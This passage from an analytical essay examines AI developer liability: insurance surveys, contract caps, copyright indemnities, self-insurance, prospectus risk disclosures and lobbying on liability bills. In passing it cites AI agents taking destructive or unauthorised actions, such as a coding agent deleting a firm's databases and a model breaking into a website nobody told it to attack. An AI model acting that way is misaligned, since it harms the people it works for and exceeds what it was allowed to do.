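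Over 60 per cent of medium-sized and large firms in the same survey believed their existing insurance already covered generative AI. Since most policies don't mention AI, many of these firms were probably guessing. Like Merck before NotPetya, they hadn't noticed a gap in their cover, so it can't have made them more careful.

Respondents to this survey most often wanted their cyber insurance to cover generative AI, and a little over 40 per cent saw a place for a separate AI policy. Trout and colleagues overstate these results when they cite the survey as showing that over 90 per cent of businesses want insurance tailored to the most advanced AI.

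The other figure they cite, that about 60 per cent of business leaders had slowed their adoption of AI, comes from a January 2026 article for the World Economic Forum. The leaders gave "concerns over potential errors and malfunctions" as their reason, which is not the same as fear of being sued. PocketOS, whose databases a coding agent deleted, had good reason to worry about malfunctions whether or not anyone could sue it.

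These surveys asked businesses about adopting or insuring AI and did not ask developers about their safety budgets. Jia and colleagues also asked what made generative AI hard to implement, but the listed answers, which included skills, data and cost, did not include liability. A survey of developers could ask how their spending on testing would change if the standard of care were clearer but the damages they expected to pay stayed the same. Developers would still know which answer supported their lobbying, and this could bias their responses.

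### What the contracts settle

Contracts remove much of the uncertainty about liability between a developer and its business customers. In 2025 the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's cloud division generally limited what each company owed a customer to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. They also excluded most claims for lost profits. Meta, which let people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers, disclaimed nearly all liability in the licence. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

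AI companies cap their own liability more often than their customers'. The contract-rating company TermScout found in 2025 that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while 38 per cent capped the customer's. In May 2026, Anthropic still had a clause limiting its liability and disclaiming warranties, according to *Anthropic API Terms* (2026) by the contract tracker ConductAtlas.

Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for all actions its services took on their instructions. Its 2024 business terms offered unfinished "beta" features as is and disclaimed responsibility for customers' reliance on them. Developers often release agents as betas, as Anthropic did in October 2024 with the feature that lets its model operate a computer. Customers may therefore have the least protection when using the features that have been tested least.

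Suppose the software firm in the flour case pays the developer $60,000 a year. The bakery recovers its $400,000 loss from the restaurant group, which recovers it from the software firm. If liability is capped at 12 months' fees, the software firm can recover at most $60,000 from the developer, or 15 per cent of the loss. As in the PocketOS case, the developer's liability to its customer is fairly clear but low.

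The bakery never agreed to the cap, so it could sue the developer for the full $400,000, though the rule against recovering pure economic loss would still be an obstacle. If the bakery won, the developer might then use its contract to recover the money from the software firm, which would shift the loss to the company with less money. OpenAI's business terms in 2024, for example, required customers to cover claims arising from applications they had built.

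Anthropic warned investors that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a cap when a company has been grossly negligent.

### The exception for copyright

Developers have accepted much more liability for copyright claims. From late 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others offered business customers indemnities, which are promises to defend them if copyright owners sue over the output of the developers' models and to pay any resulting damages. Anthropic has disclosed that some of its indemnities have no cap (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

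Copyright law was still unclear when developers made these promises. Anthropic has since agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers in a settlement that left the underlying legal questions open. Developers apparently accepted an uncertain liability because customers would otherwise have hesitated to buy.

The promises came with conditions. OpenAI's did not apply if the customer had switched off relevant filters or safety features. A developer could make a similar promise for damage done by agents and limit it to customers that keep an approval step. This would give the developer a reason to make the model safer and customers a reason to keep that step.

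In 2025 the standard terms contained no comparable promise about agents' actions. Developers may think those losses are too large or too hard to predict. Another possible reason is that many copyright owners were suing AI companies when customers asked for protection, while few people had yet sued over an agent. Customers may demand more protection if they start to fear such lawsuits. But they will bargain only over claims they expect to face, so they have no reason to seek protection from a business, such as a bakery, that can't win in court.

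### Paying claims from investors' money

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because insurers would not cover their full exposure. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though some people familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. The $300 million figure equals about eight days of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) describes the use of investors' money as self-insurance and adds that Anthropic is reportedly paying part of its copyright settlement itself.

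A developer that pays its own claims keeps the full saving when it prevents an accident, so self-insurance avoids the moral hazard that a flat premium creates. But no outside insurer inspects the developer's precautions or charges more for weak ones, so the developer has to work out for itself which measures are worth paying for.

Anthropic can afford to pay for a very large accident. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its stock market debut, puts the company's money on hand at about $131 billion. The copyright settlement is little more than 1 per cent of that. But Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so victims of a disaster would compete with its suppliers for the money.

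### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described its legal position in unusual detail in its prospectus. It told investors that customers and users might sue over the actions of rogue agents and that the legal framework was uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The Free Press Journal lists several of the questions Anthropic considers open:

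- whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms, which American law often protects from liability for what users post
- whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else
- when an agent's action legally binds the person or organisation that deployed it

If courts gave AI developers the protection that platforms have, many claims would fail at the start, whereas product liability would help claimants. Either could change how much Anthropic owes and how predictable that amount is.

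Regulators have not settled who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result that nobody foresaw.

Anthropic also warned that its current insurance policies might not provide sufficient cover, as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, according to a passage Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

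These warnings are weaker evidence than they look, because investors may sue a company that omits a risk before selling shares if that risk materialises, while disclosing it has little downside. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The warnings show that Anthropic's lawyers have noticed the uncertainty, as assumed in the economic models, but not that it has changed what Anthropic spends on testing.

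Anthropic told investors that it might delay or withhold a model if evaluations showed a need for more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an average of $5.6 billion a month. If a month's delay cost it 5 per cent of a month's revenue, it would lose $280 million. Liability alone would justify the delay only if the extra testing cut expected damages by more than that. A leading developer can lose far more in sales during a delay than it spends on testers' wages, and a modest change in the law may not outweigh those lost sales.

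### Which bills developers support

With some exceptions, developers support clear liability rules that protect them and oppose clear rules that help victims. This suggests that they want to pay less, not just to have certainty, because a company that wanted only certainty would welcome any clear rule, including strict liability for everything its agents do.

The best test is SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for the worst harms if they publish safety documents. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that rules should be consistent across states, but a liability shield in one state cannot make them so. The bill's clearest benefit to OpenAI would have been lower liability.

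OpenAI's support for the bill doesn't show how much it expects to owe. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that it will have to pay $100 billion for such a disaster. The shield would then be worth up to $10 million a year. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so qualifying for the shield would cost little extra, and OpenAI would have reason to support the bill even if it thought the risk was a hundred times smaller. DuPont's experience suggests another motive, since a company that expects to win every case still saves legal fees if nobody sues.

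Anthropic's opposition is just as hard to interpret, because either of two motives would lead it to oppose the bill. It may believe that developers should be held responsible for the harm they cause. It also markets itself as the safer company, and a developer that expects fewer accidents than its rivals gains an advantage when accidents are expensive.

In 2024, Anthropic also asked for more than clearer rules. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and let the attorney general sue those that did not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks, while Meta warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly.

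Anthropic asked legislators to rely less on enforcement before any harm occurred and more on liability after a catastrophe. The legislators accepted some of its suggestions and also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care". Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic had been willing to accept a vague standard in return for more freedom to choose its own precautions.

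Google has focused on who should pay for harm. In comments to the White House in March 2025, it argued that a model's developer can often see little of how others use the model and should not be responsible for their misuse. That rule would reduce uncertainty about who is liable by moving liability to deployers. The argument is reasonable when a customer runs a downloaded model on its own computers. It is weaker when an agent runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor it, and weaker still when the model breaks into a website that nobody told it to attack.

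Trade groups took a similar position in Europe. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, welcomed the Commission's decision to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. The industry preferred different national rules to common rules that would have made claims easier to win. This matches the earlier example, in which a developer that expects to escape most claims gains little from a clearer standard.

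Lobbying can also take money away from safety work. A law that cuts a developer's expected liability by $10 million a year is worth as much to it as tests that prevent $10 million of expected damages, even though the law prevents no accidents. The less settled the law is, the more a developer can hope to gain by influencing it, so some of the money companies spend in response to unclear liability may go to lobbyists instead of safety teams.
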